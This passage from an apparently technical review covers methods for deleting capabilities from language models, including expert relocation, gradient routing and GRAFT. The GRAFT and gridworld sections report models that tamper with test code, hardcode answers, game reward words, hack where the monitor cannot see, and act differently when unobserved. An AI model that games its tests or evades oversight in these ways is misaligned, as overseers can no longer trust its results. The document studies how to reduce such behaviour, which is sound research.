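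These options are less useful to a developer who wants only the reduced network. With complete labels, that developer could train a single model on filtered data, without modules or adapters. The adapter method, which also starts from a filtered model, performed about as well as GRAM in the 800-million-parameter experiment. For removing mind-modelling, GRAM's main advantage is that it works much better when some labels are missing.

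Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training text in proportion. The larger the model, the further GRAM and filtering each left it behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects, while performance on other subjects stayed close to normal. The researchers suggest that a small model improves on virology mostly by learning general English, which it can learn from any text, whereas a large model gains more from virology papers. If this is right, the trend may not hold for mind-modelling, because a large model can better infer what people believe and want from ordinary text and so could rely less on passages labelled as forget data.

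The largest model did unexpectedly well on virology with the virology module on, but an implementation detail seems to have distorted this result. Large training runs add up the gradients from several small batches before each update, and Roland and colleagues had changed how they did this for the 5-billion-parameter run. They believe their older procedure had diluted the modules' updates with gradients from ordinary text. They had compensated with a high auxiliary factor, which they left unchanged after fixing the dilution. In a check at 200 million parameters, the new procedure raised the ratio on subjects kept from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on subjects removed at about 0.7. The two largest sizes also had only one run each, so the trend is less certain at those sizes.

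### Moving knowledge in a model that is already trained

GRAM requires a new model trained from scratch, and nobody yet knows whether its separation survives the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Cheng Jin, Zhongtian Ma and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory took on both problems with REX (Relocating into Removable EXperts), the method in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. REX begins with a finished mixture-of-experts model. In two of the three models they used, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, each of the 40 layers has 256 experts, and the router picks the eight with the highest scores for each token:

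output = g₁ × expert₁(x) + g₂ × expert₂(x) + … + g₈ × expert₈(x)

The weights g come from the router's scores and add up to 1. These models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

The researchers first measure how often the router picks each expert for text about hazardous biology and for general text. In each layer, they copy the eight experts with the largest difference between the two rates. An expert picked for 12 per cent of biology tokens and 10 per cent of general ones is probably useful for all kinds of text. One picked for 6 per cent of biology tokens and 1 per cent of general ones is a better candidate, although it handles less biology. The copies are the target experts, which the developer will later delete. The researchers keep the originals in the model but scale them down, by half for biology in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2. Setting them to zero would badly damage general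 ability, and leaving them at full strength would let them compete with their copies for biology tokens.

The model is then trained briefly, on 164 million tokens of biology text and 109 million of general text for Qwen3.5. General text updates only the router and the original experts, and the router can't select the target experts for it. The original experts therefore learn to work without the target experts, and they gradually lose their biology knowledge because nothing in the general text reinforces it. Biology text updates only the router and the target experts. The attention heads, embeddings and shared experts don't change.

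For Qwen3.5, the researchers set the learning rate of the target experts to zero, so these experts remained copies of the originals with a little random noise added. They did the same in three of the other five combinations of model and subject. In these four cases, training taught the router to use the copies for the target subject and let the originals lose their knowledge of it, but moved no knowledge into the copies.

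Two extra losses train the router to separate the texts. Let z be the share of the routing weight that goes to the target experts, averaged over tokens and layers. The mass loss for Qwen3.5 is

on biology text: 6 × max(0, 0.75 − z)

on general text: 1 × max(0, z − 0.02)

If the target experts get 60 per cent of the weight on biology, the loss is 6 × 0.15 = 0.9, and it falls to zero when their share reaches 75 per cent. On general text, the loss penalises any share above 2 per cent.

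The mass loss leaves a gap, because a target expert can displace an original one from the top eight while receiving hardly any weight. The rank loss addresses this on general text. Let s₈ be the eighth-highest score among the original experts and h the highest among the target experts:

rank loss = 30 × max(0, 0.1 − (s₈ − h))

With s₈ at 1.50 and h at 1.45, the target expert falls short of the top eight by 0.05. This is 0.05 less than the required margin of 0.1, so the loss is 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. This training is needed because the texts given to the finished model aren't labelled as biology or non-biology, and its router has to choose among all the experts.

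Relocation raised the target experts' share of the routing weight on biology tokens from 17–27 per cent to 65–76 per cent, depending on the model. The separation was less complete on general text, where the target experts in Intern-S2 still received 20 per cent of the weight, ten times the intended ceiling.

Finally, the researchers delete the target experts and apply a light version of RMU to the remaining model. RMU pushes the model's internal vectors for biology text towards a fixed random direction, which makes them useless to later layers, and keeps the vectors for general text close to their original values. It changes only the MLPs in three early layers.

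### How much the deletion removed

The researchers measured hazardous biology with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The most striking result is for Qwen3.5. The finished model scored 80.8 per cent with the target experts in place and 32.4 per cent without them, while its score on the general exam MMLU differed by only 2.9 points. This comparison makes deletion look more powerful than it was, because the researchers had already applied RMU to everything except the target experts. The scores at each stage give a fairer picture:

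| WMDP-Bio score | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| After relocation, target experts in place | 81.8% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Target experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Target experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Original model with the same RMU, no deletion | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |

In Intern-S2, deletion alone lowered the score only from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent, which removed 28 per cent of the model's advantage over guessing. RMU then removed a further 64 per cent. Applying RMU alone to the original model lowered the score almost as much as relocation, deletion and RMU together. These figures are more relevant to deleting a capability from a finished model than the 48-point gap in Qwen3.5.

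The two sets of results for Qwen3.5 are compatible. Putting the target experts back into the cleaned model restored nearly all its biology knowledge, so they contain enough to answer most of the questions. But the model could also answer many of them without these experts until RMU disrupted the remaining parts. Relocation had copied the knowledge into removable experts without fully clearing it from the originals, as we would expect from a method that starts by copying experts and leaves the originals in place.

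The drop in score still depended on which experts were deleted. As a control, the researchers took Intern-S2 after relocation, kept the target experts and deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts. The average score over five random selections was 78.9 per cent, almost unchanged from 79.4, compared with 64.3 when they deleted the target experts. A harder test would be to delete the source experts from the untouched model. The router already tended to send biology inputs to those experts, so this would show how much of the 15-point drop came from relocation and how much from choosing the right experts to delete.

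The separate parts of the training made modest differences. With the gradient mask alone, Intern-S2 scored 68.4 per cent after deletion, against 64.3 with the full procedure. Leaving out only the routing losses gave 70.2, which is worse than the mask alone, so the parts' effects are not additive. Each figure comes from a single run, and a gap of two or three points may not mean much.

Intern-S2 also lost knowledge of biology and health. Its score on the ten MMLU subjects in those fields fell from 88.7 to 68.2 per cent, while the other subjects fell by about a point. With RMU alone, the score on those ten subjects was 85.8 per cent, so relocation and deletion caused most of the loss. This fits the view that relocation and deletion remove knowledge, whereas RMU mostly suppresses answers.

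### Scores after further training

The strongest evidence for REX comes from training the model further. The researchers fine-tuned each version on 250 million tokens of instructions and answers, with the life-science material removed.

| WMDP-Bio before → after 250 million tokens | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 41.6% → 78.8% | 33.3% → 81.0% | 48.5% → 71.5% |
| Target experts deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4% → 63.0% | 29.6% → 64.6% | 33.6% → 55.7% |
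| Target experts put back, deleted after fine-tuning | 32.4% → 42.8% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 33.6% → 41.3% |

Fine-tuning reversed almost all of the unlearning from RMU alone, even though the researchers could identify no biology in the fine-tuning data. REX did much better, especially when they put the target experts back for the fine-tuning and deleted them at the end. Their explanation is that the router sends anything related to biology to the target experts, so deleting those experts removes most of what the model relearns. The final scores for cybersecurity were lower still, between 27.3 and 34.0 per cent, although the original models also had less knowledge of that subject.

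The removal lasts under later training, as Jin and colleagues claim, when the developer does that training before release. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have the target experts, so nothing would absorb what the model relearns if they train it further. The closest comparison is the middle row of the table, where the developer deletes the experts first and ordinary fine-tuning then brings the scores back to between 55.7 and 64.6 per cent. A company that kept its model on its own servers could avoid this risk, but would have to put the target experts back each time it updated the model.

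The order of training steps creates another difficulty for mind-modelling. Almost all the conversations used to train an assistant involve working out what somebody wants. If the target experts are present during this training, they will probably learn much of how to help people, and deleting them would remove that too. If they are absent, the rest of the network will have to learn to model users to give good answers.

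### What each method would need for mind-modelling

Relocation takes less training, so it is the easier way to start. REX needed fewer than 300 million tokens for each move, while Roland and colleagues trained their 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion. For cybersecurity, where hazardous text was scarce, REX used at most about 12 million. A research group could feasibly train on that many tokens of stories about beliefs and repeat the experiment if it failed.

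Choosing which experts to copy would need more care than it did for biology. Selecting the experts that a model uses more for belief stories than for web pages would probably find experts for fiction, names and dialogue. Comparing belief stories with stories about outdated photographs or schedules, as in the localizer studies, would be stricter. Even then, the copied experts might mostly track objects, since the units found by localizers seem to do that too. The general text would also need as much care as SGTM's retain data, and the educational web pages that REX used would not be suitable.

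A more serious limit is that REX never moves anything out of the attention heads. The researchers acknowledge that some hazardous knowledge stays there and in the shared experts, and RMU doesn't change the attention heads either. Tracking beliefs seems to depend heavily on those heads, so a model would keep much of what it uses to track them after losing every target expert.

Training from scratch could prevent this, because a developer can keep belief stories from updating the core's attention heads. With GRAM, that would mean setting the auxiliary spread to zero and accepting a weaker core. The modules would need changing too, because they are MLPs and can only use what the core's attention heads retrieve. Heads never trained on belief stories might not retrieve the right details. It seems sensible to add a few removable attention heads to each module, much as Shilov and colleagues designated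 one head per layer. The modules would probably also need to be larger than a tenth of an MLP, the size that was enough for virology.

GRAM's labels, like SGTM's, apply to whole examples. A mixture-of-experts model can send each token to different experts, which suits a capability that only parts of a paragraph need. But the router has to learn which tokens depend on somebody's mind, and REX trained its router with labels for whole collections of text. Labelling each sentence by the kind of thinking it involves, with social thinking as one kind, would suit this better.

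## A language model built with a social-reasoning expert

MiCRo, the design introduced in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025), is the closest existing attempt to give mind-modelling its own module in a language model. The group labelled sentences by the kind of thinking they involve and used the labels to train a separate expert for social reasoning. Badr AlKhamissi, the lead author, also led the first of the localizer studies. The group wanted models that are easier to interpret and steer, and didn't plan to remove an ability permanently, so it isn't surprising that their social expert doesn't confine mind-modelling to its own parameters.

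### Four copies of every layer

MiCRo begins with a small language model that has already been trained, such as Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers make four copies of each layer, called experts, and name them after networks in the human brain. The language expert corresponds to the regions that process words, and the logic expert to a network that becomes more active as tasks get harder. The social expert corresponds to the theory-of-mind network, and the world expert to the default mode network, which is active when people remember or imagine things. In each layer, a small router sends each token to one of the four experts, so the model does about as much calculation per token as the original.

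Each copy includes the layer's attention heads, whereas most mixture-of-experts models copy only the MLPs and share the heads. Copying the heads suits mind-modelling because belief tracking relies heavily on them. When the social expert processes a token, it uses its own keys and values for all earlier tokens, so it can learn its own pattern of attention to the earlier parts of a story.

The researchers also tried copying only the MLPs. The experts specialized as intended in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but not in the 3-billion-parameter one or in a 1.7-billion-parameter model from another family. The failure wasn't limited to the social expert, so it isn't evidence about theory of mind specifically. It does give some support for including attention heads in any module a developer means to delete.

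### A small seed and a long final stage

The first stage of training uses only 3,055 questions with worked answers, about a thousand each for logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. OpenAI's o1 model wrote many of the answers, and GPT-4o then assigned every sentence to one of the four experts. During this stage, each sentence's tokens go to its assigned expert. The language expert has no questions of its own, so it learns from the sentences GPT-4o assigned to it.

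Of the examples meant to make this expert social, 531 come from a general dataset on social reasoning. Another 328 come from two theory-of-mind tests: FanToM, which uses conversations in which some speakers miss part of what the others say, and BigToM, which uses short stories about beliefs. The rest cover irony, metaphor, humour, the causes of emotions and similar matters. The listed amounts add up to 1,128, but the stated total is 1,028, so at least one figure is wrong. With either total, theory-of-mind tests supply less than a third of the examples.

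In the second stage, the researchers freeze the experts and train the router on the same examples, so that it learns to choose an expert without being given the label. In the third, they train all the model's weights on 939,000 examples of instructions and answers from a public collection called Tülu 3, which have no sentence labels. There were only 0.3 per cent as many labelled examples, yet the division of labour persisted, and the share of tokens that the router sent to each expert hardly changed during this final stage.

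### Evidence that the experts specialize

The router sends text about minds to the social expert. One sample question is why Sarah looked away when John asked if she was okay, and the answer is that she didn't want him to see she was upset. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the router heavily favoured the social expert on Empathy, a dataset of emotional reactions to news stories, and the logic expert on mathematics problems. But this shows only where the router sends such text, and another expert might handle it just as well.

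Removing experts is a more direct test. The models became much worse at mathematics without the logic expert, but slightly better without the social expert. In the first version of the paper, removing the expert that seemed least relevant raised the Llama-based model's score on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 34.7 to 39.0 per cent. AlKhamissi and colleagues list the social expert as the least relevant one for mathematics. So a developer can apparently remove this expert without harming at least one unrelated ability, which most ablations of ordinary networks failed to do.

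Removing the language expert lowered almost all scores, often to the level of guessing. The early layers send nearly all tokens to this expert, whatever their subject, and later layers send them mostly to the other experts. A sentence about someone's feelings therefore passes through the language expert before it reaches the social one.

The researchers also tried their localizers on the finished models. The language localizer mostly picked out units in the language expert, and a localizer based on difficult tasks mostly picked out units in the logic expert. The theory-of-mind localizer only weakly identified the social expert. The researchers suggest that it had too few stimuli, with ten pairs of stories against 240 pairs for language and 100 for difficult tasks. This is plausible because ten pairs worked badly on ordinary models. Alternatively, much of the model's response to beliefs may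 happen in the other experts. The 1,400 items from Tsvilodub and colleagues could help decide between these explanations, but nobody seems to have tried them on MiCRo.

In sample conversations, the model without its social expert gave coherent, analytical answers that lacked empathy. This change of tone is weak evidence that the model had become worse at modelling minds, because a system could stop sounding sympathetic and still predict accurately how its reader will react. In that case, removing the expert would not reduce the risk of manipulation.

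### The missing test

Neither version of the paper reports a theory-of-mind test with the social expert removed. The first version did give the intact models ToMi, the test about moved objects that the localizer studies used:

| ToMi score | Based on Llama-3.2-1B | Based on OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with the same training data | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Four experts, sentences assigned at random | 53.1% | 52.8% |
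| MiCRo | 59.2% | 53.6% |
| MiCRo without the expert judged least relevant | 58.1% | 54.0% |

The researchers chose which expert to remove in the last row by intuition, so it was presumably not the social one. With 618 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so MiCRo's lead over the ordinary models could be due to chance. If guessing between two locations scores about 50 per cent, none of these models had much theory of mind, so removing an expert could not reduce it by much.

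AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) presented the later version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It drops ToMi, adds larger models, and compares the models' behaviour with humans' on ten measures, such as risk taking and learning rate, none of them a measure of theory of mind. Its ablations cover two mathematics tests and two broad collections of tasks, MMLU and BBH.

The nearest substitute is a group of tasks from MMLU and BBH that GPT-4o classed as social. The MMLU tasks cover public relations, sociology and moral disputes. The BBH tasks are recommending films, judging whether statements about sport are plausible, working out who is lying in a logic puzzle, and spotting sarcasm. Only the sarcasm task clearly requires a model of what somebody means. GPT-4o classed MMLU's psychology exams as world knowledge. Even with this loose definition of social, removing the world expert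 also significantly reduced performance on the social tasks in BBH. Ablations of the OLMo-based model gave less clear results on both collections.

The missing experiment would be easy to run, because the group has released its code, data and models, and the smaller models are built on networks of around a billion parameters. A researcher could remove each expert in turn and give the model several theory-of-mind tests, leaving out FanToM and BigToM because the experts trained on them. The model with randomly assigned experts would make a good control. If removing one of its experts harmed theory of mind as much as removing MiCRo's social expert did, the social expert would not be especially important for theory of mind.

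### Why deleting the expert would leave the ability behind

We should expect such a test to find that much of the model's theory of mind remains. All four experts begin as copies of the same layers, taken from a model already trained on a vast amount of human writing, so whatever that model had learned about beliefs and desires is also in the logic, language and world experts. Deleting the social expert removes one copy and the changes that later training made to it.

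The other experts can also keep learning about minds. In the final stage, the researchers no longer use labels for single sentences, so a story about a mistaken belief can train the world expert if the router sends part of the story there. The language expert is certain to learn from such stories, because it processes most tokens in the early layers.

Some leakage probably occurs in the first stage too, despite the labels. Suppose a worked answer states that the keys were moved to the drawer while Tom was out, and then that Tom still thinks they are in the bowl. GPT-4o labels the first statement as world knowledge and the second as social. To predict the second, the social expert attends to vectors that the world expert produced for the first in lower layers. Backpropagation follows the same path in reverse, so the loss on the social statement can change the world expert's weights. AlKhamissi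 and colleagues describe no step that would block this.

After an expert is deleted, its tokens go to the remaining experts. EPFL's *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoner (MiCRo) Expert Routing Visualizer*, an online demonstration by the same group, lets a user switch off an expert and redistributes the routing percentages among the others. Suppose the router gives a token a probability of 0.6 for the social expert, 0.2 for world, 0.15 for language and 0.05 for logic. With the social expert off, the other three probabilities rise proportionally to 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, and the token goes to the world expert. The world expert started as an exact copy of the social expert and has since trained on hundreds of thousands of conversations.

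This is useful for steering a model, since a user who switches off an expert still wants fluent answers, but it is a serious weakness for removal. A drop in test scores would show how much worse the substitute expert performs, which may greatly understate how much the social expert had learned.

### Expert families in Command A+

A test on a much larger model gives more reason for caution. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) studied Command A+, Cohere's 218-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. It has 128 experts and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that is always on. As is usual in such models, nobody assigned subjects to the experts.

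The researchers recorded which experts the router favoured for six kinds of material: mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They grouped the 16 experts it favoured most for each kind, relative to other material, into a family. They registered the six families before removing anything, so they couldn't pick the ones that happened to give good results.

They removed a family by setting its router scores to minus infinity, which makes the router choose other experts, much as in MiCRo. They counted a family as a module if it met two conditions. First, removing it had to raise the loss on its own material by more than removing 16 random experts usually did (the mean of about ten random draws plus two standard deviations). Second, the loss on any other material of the same type (language or capability) could rise by at most a third as much. A stricter rule required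 both conditions to hold at the unfavourable ends of the 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Family removed | Rise in loss on its own material | Level to beat, from random experts | Largest rise on other material | Simple rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
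| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Fail | Fail |
| General knowledge | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | Fail | Fail |

Only Arabic passed both rules. Removing its family raised the model's perplexity on Arabic about sixfold, from 8.2 to 49. Spanish passed the simple rule by 0.002 and code failed it by 0.009, so the count of three passes could easily have been two or four.

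Some verdicts also depended on how the researchers measured the damage. Removing the Spanish family seemed to damage only Spanish on one set of texts, but it also damaged Arabic on Wikipedia articles. Mathematics looked separate from general reasoning when they measured the likelihood the model gave to correct solutions. But when the model had to solve problems itself, removing the mathematics family lowered its score by 16 points in mathematics and 11 points on a general exam. These samples were small, and the 16 points represent four problems out of 25. The researchers repeated the ablations on a version of the model with more precise weights and got the same main result, with Arabic again the only family to pass the strict rule.

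As a check on their method, Salomone and colleagues also examined Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model in which earlier work had found separate sets of experts for languages and tasks. They found the same separation. However, their figures for it describe which experts the router picks, so they don't show that the ablation test would detect a real module.

Salomone and colleagues didn't test a family for social reasoning, and they point out that MiCRo, unlike Command A+, was trained to be modular. Their results therefore don't refute MiCRo, but they do show that routing alone can establish little. Removing up to 32 of the experts that Command A+ used most widely lowered its score on the general exam by only about 11 points, although their wide use had made them look essential. Other experts evidently made up for much of the loss.

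The exception also suggests that mind-modelling would be hard to confine. A router can easily recognize Arabic by its script and vocabulary, whereas mathematics and code seem to share a good deal of computation with other abilities. Mind-modelling is closer to mathematics than to Arabic because it uses ordinary vocabulary and relies on entity tracking.

### When unlearning changes only the router

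Rerouting can also make unlearning look more successful than it was. In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of ordinary unlearning methods on mixture-of-experts models. These methods train the model to do badly on the forget data. They can do this by erasing knowledge from the experts, or by changing the router so that questions no longer reach the experts that could still answer them.

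Changing the router is the easier way because a single router matrix in each layer controls access to every expert, so a small change to it has a large effect. Zhu and colleagues found that gradients were larger for the router than for the experts, which pushes training towards this shortcut.

They measured the disruption by comparing the experts chosen for the same retain data before and after unlearning:

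routing stability = experts chosen both times ÷ experts chosen at least once

If the router picks experts 1, 2, 3 and 4 before unlearning and 3, 4, 5 and 6 afterwards, two of the six experts appear in both sets, so the stability is 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33. Standard unlearning lowered stability from 1 to between 0.21 and 0.45, which helps explain why the models also got worse at things they were supposed to keep.

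This measure uses only retain data, so it can't show whether the forget knowledge survived. To test that, the researchers simulated an attacker who has access to the weights and forces the model to use its original experts. The attack recovered 11 per cent of the knowledge. The rest was either gone or could not be recovered by this attack.

GRIP, which stands for Geometric Routing Invariance Preservation, limits what unlearning can do to the router. The router's score for an expert is the dot product of the expert's row in the matrix with the token's vector x. When retain data uses an expert, GRIP permits only changes to that row that leave the score alone:

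change to the row · x = 0

If x is (1, 2), a change of (2, −1) is allowed because its dot product with x is 2 − 2 = 0, but a change of (1, 0) is not. Scores for experts that the token didn't use may change, as long as those experts remain unselected. Enforcing this for all the retain data would take too much computation, so GRIP approximates it on small batches during training, or corrects the router once at the end. Routing stability rose to at least 0.94, and the attack then recovered only 3 per cent. Since the training mostly couldn't reroute tokens, it had to change the experts themselves.

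In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the knowledgeable expert stays in the model but the router doesn't select it, whereas in MiCRo the social expert is removed and the router selects another in its place. In both cases, a test of the model's ordinary behaviour can't separate the effect of the changed routing from that of any lost knowledge. If a developer publishes the weights with the social expert switched off but not deleted, anyone can switch it on again.

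### Turning the social expert into a container

The developer would first need to train from scratch, or start from a model whose earlier training had already kept mind-modelling out of the layers to be copied. If every expert begins with a finished model's understanding of people, choosing later training data carefully will not remove that understanding from the three experts left after the social one is deleted. Either option gives up much of MiCRo's convenience, since AlKhamissi and colleagues needed only four GPUs (the processors used to train neural networks) for their smaller models.

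The labels would then have to determine which expert learns from each sentence throughout training. The simplest way is to extend the first two stages to all the data and drop the third. The labels would send social sentences to the social expert, and masks would keep those sentences from changing any other weights, including those they reach through attention. The router would train only afterwards, with the experts frozen, so it could learn to choose between experts without causing the wrong one to learn. Somebody would have to label far more than 3,055 examples, and the labels would have to concern beliefs, desires and intentions, not humour and metaphor.

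The early layers also need to change, because the language expert currently processes almost everything there. With strict masks, the language expert could still process social sentences but would no longer learn from them. The social expert would need some weights in those layers to learn whatever the language expert had not.

Finally, the design should not require choosing a substitute for the deleted expert. In MiCRo, the social expert alone processes each token sent to it in a given layer, including the token's grammar, so deleting the expert forces the model to send those tokens elsewhere. Roland and colleagues' always-on core avoids this. If the social expert only added its output to the core's, a developer could delete the expert without rerouting tokens, and the core would work as before. The core would have learned nothing from sentences labelled as social, so it would probably handle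 ordinary conversation poorly, to a degree that depends on how much of the training text carried that label.

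## Routing what a system learns about others from reward

A developer can label text about beliefs before training starts. But assistants and other agents also learn from reward. They act and receive a score, and training adjusts them to score higher. If a good guess about a person raises the score, an agent may learn to model people without any labelled passage. The agent produces its own data during this training, so a developer who wants to confine what it learns about people has to label its behaviour.

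### Labels for whole episodes

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as a conversation or a walk through a maze. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms for learning from reward, each episode changes every weight in proportion to

return × gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken

The return is the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. A high return makes all the actions in the episode more likely, including those that contributed nothing. Each episode adds its own term to the update, so a developer can label an episode by what happened in it and let its term change only certain weights, using masks that work as they do for text.

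However, the label comes after the behaviour and covers all of it. If an assistant notices that a user is in a hurry and also repairs her spreadsheet, a single label on that episode sends what the assistant learns from both to the same weights.

### An agent that could reach two kinds of square

Cloud and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a very small agent on a five-by-five grid. Each grid has a diamond square and a ghost square in random positions, and an episode ends when the agent reaches either of them or has taken 32 steps. The researchers wanted the agent to go to diamonds and not ghosts. But the training procedure could use information about which square the agent had reached only if that square was under oversight, which happened at random with a set probability. The agent could see which squares were under oversight.

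Reward alone can't produce the right behaviour here. Any reward function has to reward an unsupervised ghost and an unsupervised diamond equally, so the agent does best by taking whichever is closer.

The agent's network had two experts and a gate, g, that mixed them:

output = g × diamond expert + (1 − g) × ghost expert

Reaching either square earned a reward of 1. When the agent reached a supervised diamond, the episode updated the diamond expert but not the ghost expert, and an extra loss trained the gate to favour the diamond expert. When it reached a supervised ghost, the experts' roles were reversed. All other episodes trained the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers fixed g at 1, which has the same effect as deleting the ghost expert.

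Two comparison agents had no routing. One received a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and 1 for reaching anything else. It learned to avoid those ghosts and to visit nearby ghosts that weren't under oversight. The other trained only on episodes with a known outcome. When oversight was below 40 per cent, it never learned to take the shortest route to the diamond, however long it trained.

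Routing did much better when labels were scarce. It performed at a useful level with 1 per cent oversight, and with 5 per cent it did about as well as the other two agents did with 30. The researchers also trained an agent that broke the rules of the task, giving it a random tenth of the episodes with every outcome revealed. At 10 per cent oversight, the routed agent learned three to four times faster than this agent early on, but its final return was about 0.2 lower, where reaching a diamond at once is worth 1. The routed agent almost never headed for a ghost, but it would step on one that lay on its way to a diamond, because fixing the gate had removed the attraction to ghosts without adding any aversion to them.

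The experts needed both the gate and the routing to specialize reliably. When the researchers fixed the gate at one half during training, the experts began to specialize but then, on average, lost the difference. With a working gate but no routing, they didn't specialize reliably. The experiment demonstrates the principle cleanly, but its two behaviours, walking to one square and walking to another, are very easy to tell apart.

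### How GRAFT uses a monitor

Ward and colleagues brought the idea to language models with GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), the method behind the experiment on tampering with test code. They start from a trained model and freeze it. They then add two small adapters alongside the MLP in every layer:

output = MLP(x) + kept adapter(x) + removable adapter(x)

A monitor reads each episode and flags any reward hacking it detects. Flagged episodes update only the removable adapter, while the others update both that adapter and the parameters that are kept. The monitor never changes the reward, so the model earns no extra reward by hiding its behaviour from the monitor. The researchers delete the removable adapter at the end of training.

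In one of their toy tasks, a model with 135 million parameters answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earns a reward of 1.0. On questions about colour, the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" each add 0.1, up to 0.3, and using them is the hack. The monitor detects all of them except "indeed".

The training algorithm has the model answer each question many times and compares each answer's reward with an average. GRAFT calculates that average from only the unflagged answers. For the four example answers below, the average is (1.0 + 1.1) ÷ 2 = 1.05.

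| Answer | Reward | Flagged | Reward minus average | Adapters updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No | −0.05 | Both |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes | +0.05 | Removable only |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No | +0.05 | Both |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | Yes | −0.95 | Removable only |

The algorithm then divides each difference by the spread of the rewards, which doesn't change the signs. If the developer instead subtracted 2 from the reward of each flagged answer, the four rewards would be 1.0, −0.9, 1.1 and −1.9. The answer with "indeed" would have the highest reward, and the model that Ward and colleagues trained with such a penalty learned to write "indeed" consistently.

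The third row of the table has the same problem, because both adapters learn from it to write "indeed". The masks don't prevent this. If GRAFT works, it must be because such answers become rare or because the kept adapter learns very little from each one.

The kept adapter also has to work without the removable one. In some episodes, the researchers therefore switch the removable adapter off and train the kept adapter alone, which they call anchor training. Ideally, hacking is impossible in these episodes. The researchers had no suitable substitute for the toy tasks, so they used the same task with a penalty for flagged answers, which still lets the monitor influence the reward slightly. Without any anchor training, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six toy environments.

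### Results from 135 million to 32 billion parameters

The main experiment, with arithmetic puzzles and editable test code, used Qwen3-8B and ordinary programming problems for the anchor training. The monitor caught one trick, replacing the test with one that always passes. Deleting the removable adapter cut cheating of all kinds to 1.6 per cent of attempts, from up to 38 per cent for this trick alone. The rate before reward training was 4.7 per cent. The researchers also trained a version in which every episode updated both adapters. It still cheated in about 22 per cent of attempts after they deleted one adapter, so routing accounted for most of the reduction.

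The model also got better at the puzzles themselves. After deletion, it solved about 16 percentage points more of them than before training, in a version of the task where cheating was impossible. (A table in the paper's appendix gives 79.2 per cent against 60.2, which would be 19 points.)

In the six toy environments, GRAFT left less hacking after deletion than any other method the researchers tried, and it improved on the original model at the intended tasks. Penalties and filtering produced models that hacked almost entirely in undetected ways. Even when the monitor caught only a tenth of the detectable hacks, GRAFT often greatly reduced hacking. One environment rewards flattering words, such as "wonderful" and "lovely", in replies to a boss or a curious student. The reward counts words from a list of six, so a model can earn it without modelling how the boss feels.

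The largest test trained Qwen3-32B on fixed transcripts of other models doing programming tasks, instead of on reward. Half of the transcripts contained reward hacking, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of those. When a prompt told the finished model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks. The untrained model cheated on roughly 30 per cent of them, as did a model trained only on honest transcripts, and a version of GRAFT without routing cheated on about 80 per cent. Without that prompt, most of the methods cheated on fewer than 5 per cent of tasks, so the experiment can't establish an advantage in normal use. Each method also had only one training run.

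Ward and colleagues report several failures of GRAFT. It often does worse at the intended task than a simple penalty, perhaps because the removable adapter learns useful skills from unflagged episodes. In a harder version of a number-sorting task, the model copied out the unsorted list every time, so there was no correct behaviour to reward. In the addition task, reversing which words the monitor could detect resulted in a model that hacked about 60 per cent of the time. When only half of the arithmetic puzzles allowed cheating, a much simpler method called inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT. Inoculation prompting involves telling the model to cheat during training and dropping the instruction afterwards.

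### Why undetected hacks disappeared

Ward and colleagues suggest that training may not have reinforced other ways of cheating because the model could already pass any puzzle by replacing the test, so a second method would have brought no extra reward. This explanation fits the 8-billion-parameter experiment, where the undetectable kinds of cheating never took hold. It can't explain the result with fixed transcripts, or the toy tasks in which the model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training.

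In those cases, the removable adapter may already have made undetected hacks likely, and training changes weights less for behaviour the model is already likely to produce. Absorption is another possibility, but the researchers call their evidence for it weak. They mostly didn't find the clear difference in gradient sizes between the two sets of weights that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

The first explanation is the most promising for mind-modelling. If the removable adapter has already learned to predict users well, a second model of users in the kept adapter would earn little extra reward, so training would be unlikely to produce one. This is conjecture, and it applies only while the removable adapter is on. In anchor training it is off, so any reward for understanding people trains the kept adapter. The anchor tasks would therefore have to be as free of people as SGTM's retain data,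 and programming problems with automatic tests are a reasonable choice.

The removable adapter learned more than the trick it was trained on. On a different set of programming problems, the model with both adapters on cheated 40 per cent of the time, mostly by writing the expected answers into its code, which was impossible in the training task. Deleting the removable adapter lowered the rate to 10 per cent, close to the original model's 12 per cent. But the adapter hardly raised the rate of cheating in four of five further variations on the instructions, so what it had learned was only moderately general.

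### Abilities and inclinations

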